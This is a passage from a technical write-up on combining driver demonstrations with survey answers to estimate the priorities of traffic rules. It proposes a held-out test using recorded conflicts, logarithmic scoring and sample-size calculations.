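Robotics researchers combine the two kinds of data in a similar way. Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use demonstrations to find roughly which weights are plausible, then ask people to compare trajectories. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* uses the same order. The calculation multiplies the probability of the demonstrations by the probability of the answers, much as the joint model adds their logarithms. Each source has a constant for how reliably people choose the better option. A designer who fixes both constants in advance assumes a value for the scale factor that transport economists estimate.

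This approach reduces the number of questions needed when the demonstrations contain trade-offs. If they contain no rule conflicts, the ranking of the rules has to be learned entirely from the answers. The demonstrations can still show which speeds and gaps are normal, which helps make the questions realistic.

A demonstration made for a robot may also be more like an answer than a record of ordinary behavior. The person is showing what the robot should do, knows that someone is watching, and may lose nothing by being patient. Her demonstrations and answers could therefore agree without either matching what she does on an ordinary day.

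The 2025 method by Karagulle and colleagues accepts either comparisons or demonstrations but doesn't combine them. Combining them would require an arbitrary choice of how to weight the two objectives, because one is a number of correctly ordered pairs and the other is a total score. Using a probability model for each source avoids that choice but requires assumptions about how people make errors.

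Helou and colleagues also recommend using both kinds of data. Demonstrations are more realistic but hard to obtain for rare or dangerous scenes, which simulated comparisons can cover in many variations.

### A test on held-out conflicts

A convincing test would ask people for their rule priorities, fix those priorities, and then use them to predict choices in recorded conflicts that were not used to estimate them. A data-mining pipeline can find these conflicts by selecting scenes based on the situation before the driver chose. Researchers should set the list of rules, the thresholds, the starting moment and the assumed reaction time before they see the drivers' choices.

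They then divide the conflicts into a calibration set, for estimating the scale and the constants, and a test set. Clips of the same van on the same street belong in the same set, since otherwise the model could score well by recognizing the location. Helou and colleagues similarly never split a scenario between training and test data. It is also best to keep all of one driver's recordings together.

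Next, the researchers recruit respondents who resemble the recorded drivers in age, experience and region. Each respondent sees constructed scenes that involve the same rules and stop at the moment of choice, then says what she would do. Judgments of what a driver should do don't belong in this test, because the test concerns behavior.

The researchers combine these answers with the calibration set, publish the weights and the scale, and calculate a probability for each choice in the test set. They do all this before looking at what the drivers did. If they adjust the weights afterward, they need new conflicts for another test.

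Counting correct predictions can fail to distinguish between models. Suppose 73 of 100 drivers in the test set swing wide. A model that gives each driver an 88 percent chance of swinging wide and one that gives each a 73 percent chance both predict that every driver will swing wide, so both are right 73 times. A logarithmic score, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual choice, is lower, and therefore better, for the 73 percent model.

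| Predicted share who swing wide | Correct predictions | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | no better than guessing | 0.69 |
| 88% (answers alone) | 73 of 100 | 0.67 |
| 73% (answers with a scale of 0.5) | 73 of 100 | 0.58 |

The overconfident model scores hardly better than a coin toss, although it ranks the options correctly.

Researchers should also compare the combined model with simpler ones. The simplest always predicts the most common choice in the calibration set. Another fits the weights to the calibration set alone, and a third uses a ranking that engineers wrote without any data. If the combined model doesn't predict better than these, the answers weren't worth collecting for this purpose. A model fitted to the test set itself, like the one with a correlation of 0.58 in the Swiss study, gives a rough idea of how well any model of this kind could do.

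The test needs many conflicts. If 73 percent of 30 drivers swing wide, the 95 percent interval runs from about 57 to 89 percent, which includes the overconfident prediction of 88 percent. With 100 drivers, the interval runs from 64 to 82 percent, which excludes it. That is for a single trade-off, so testing ten pairs of rules separately would take about a thousand conflicts.

The pattern of errors can show what went wrong. If the model usually picks the majority's choice but is too confident everywhere, the scale is wrong. If it picks the wrong side whenever progress is involved, drivers probably give progress more weight than respondents admit. If it errs mainly when a car is approaching, that suggests it doesn't account for oncoming traffic.

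To test individual transfer, the researchers could instead question volunteers and record the volunteers' own cars for several months. An average driver may meet few conflicts in that time, so this version would have to focus on common ones such as blocked lanes. Volunteers may also try to drive as they said they would. To check for this, the researchers could question half of them before the recordings and half afterward. If the first group's answers match their driving no better than the second group's, the volunteers probably aren't changing their driving to fit their answers.

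The test set can also partly check whether the scale carries over to more severe conflicts. The researchers could estimate the scale from drivers who pass parked vans when the oncoming lane is empty, then predict what drivers do when a cyclist is beside the van, and finally when a cyclist swerves out suddenly. If the same scale works at each step, it becomes more plausible for the next one. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, the researchers shouldn't use 0.5 for a choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a car.
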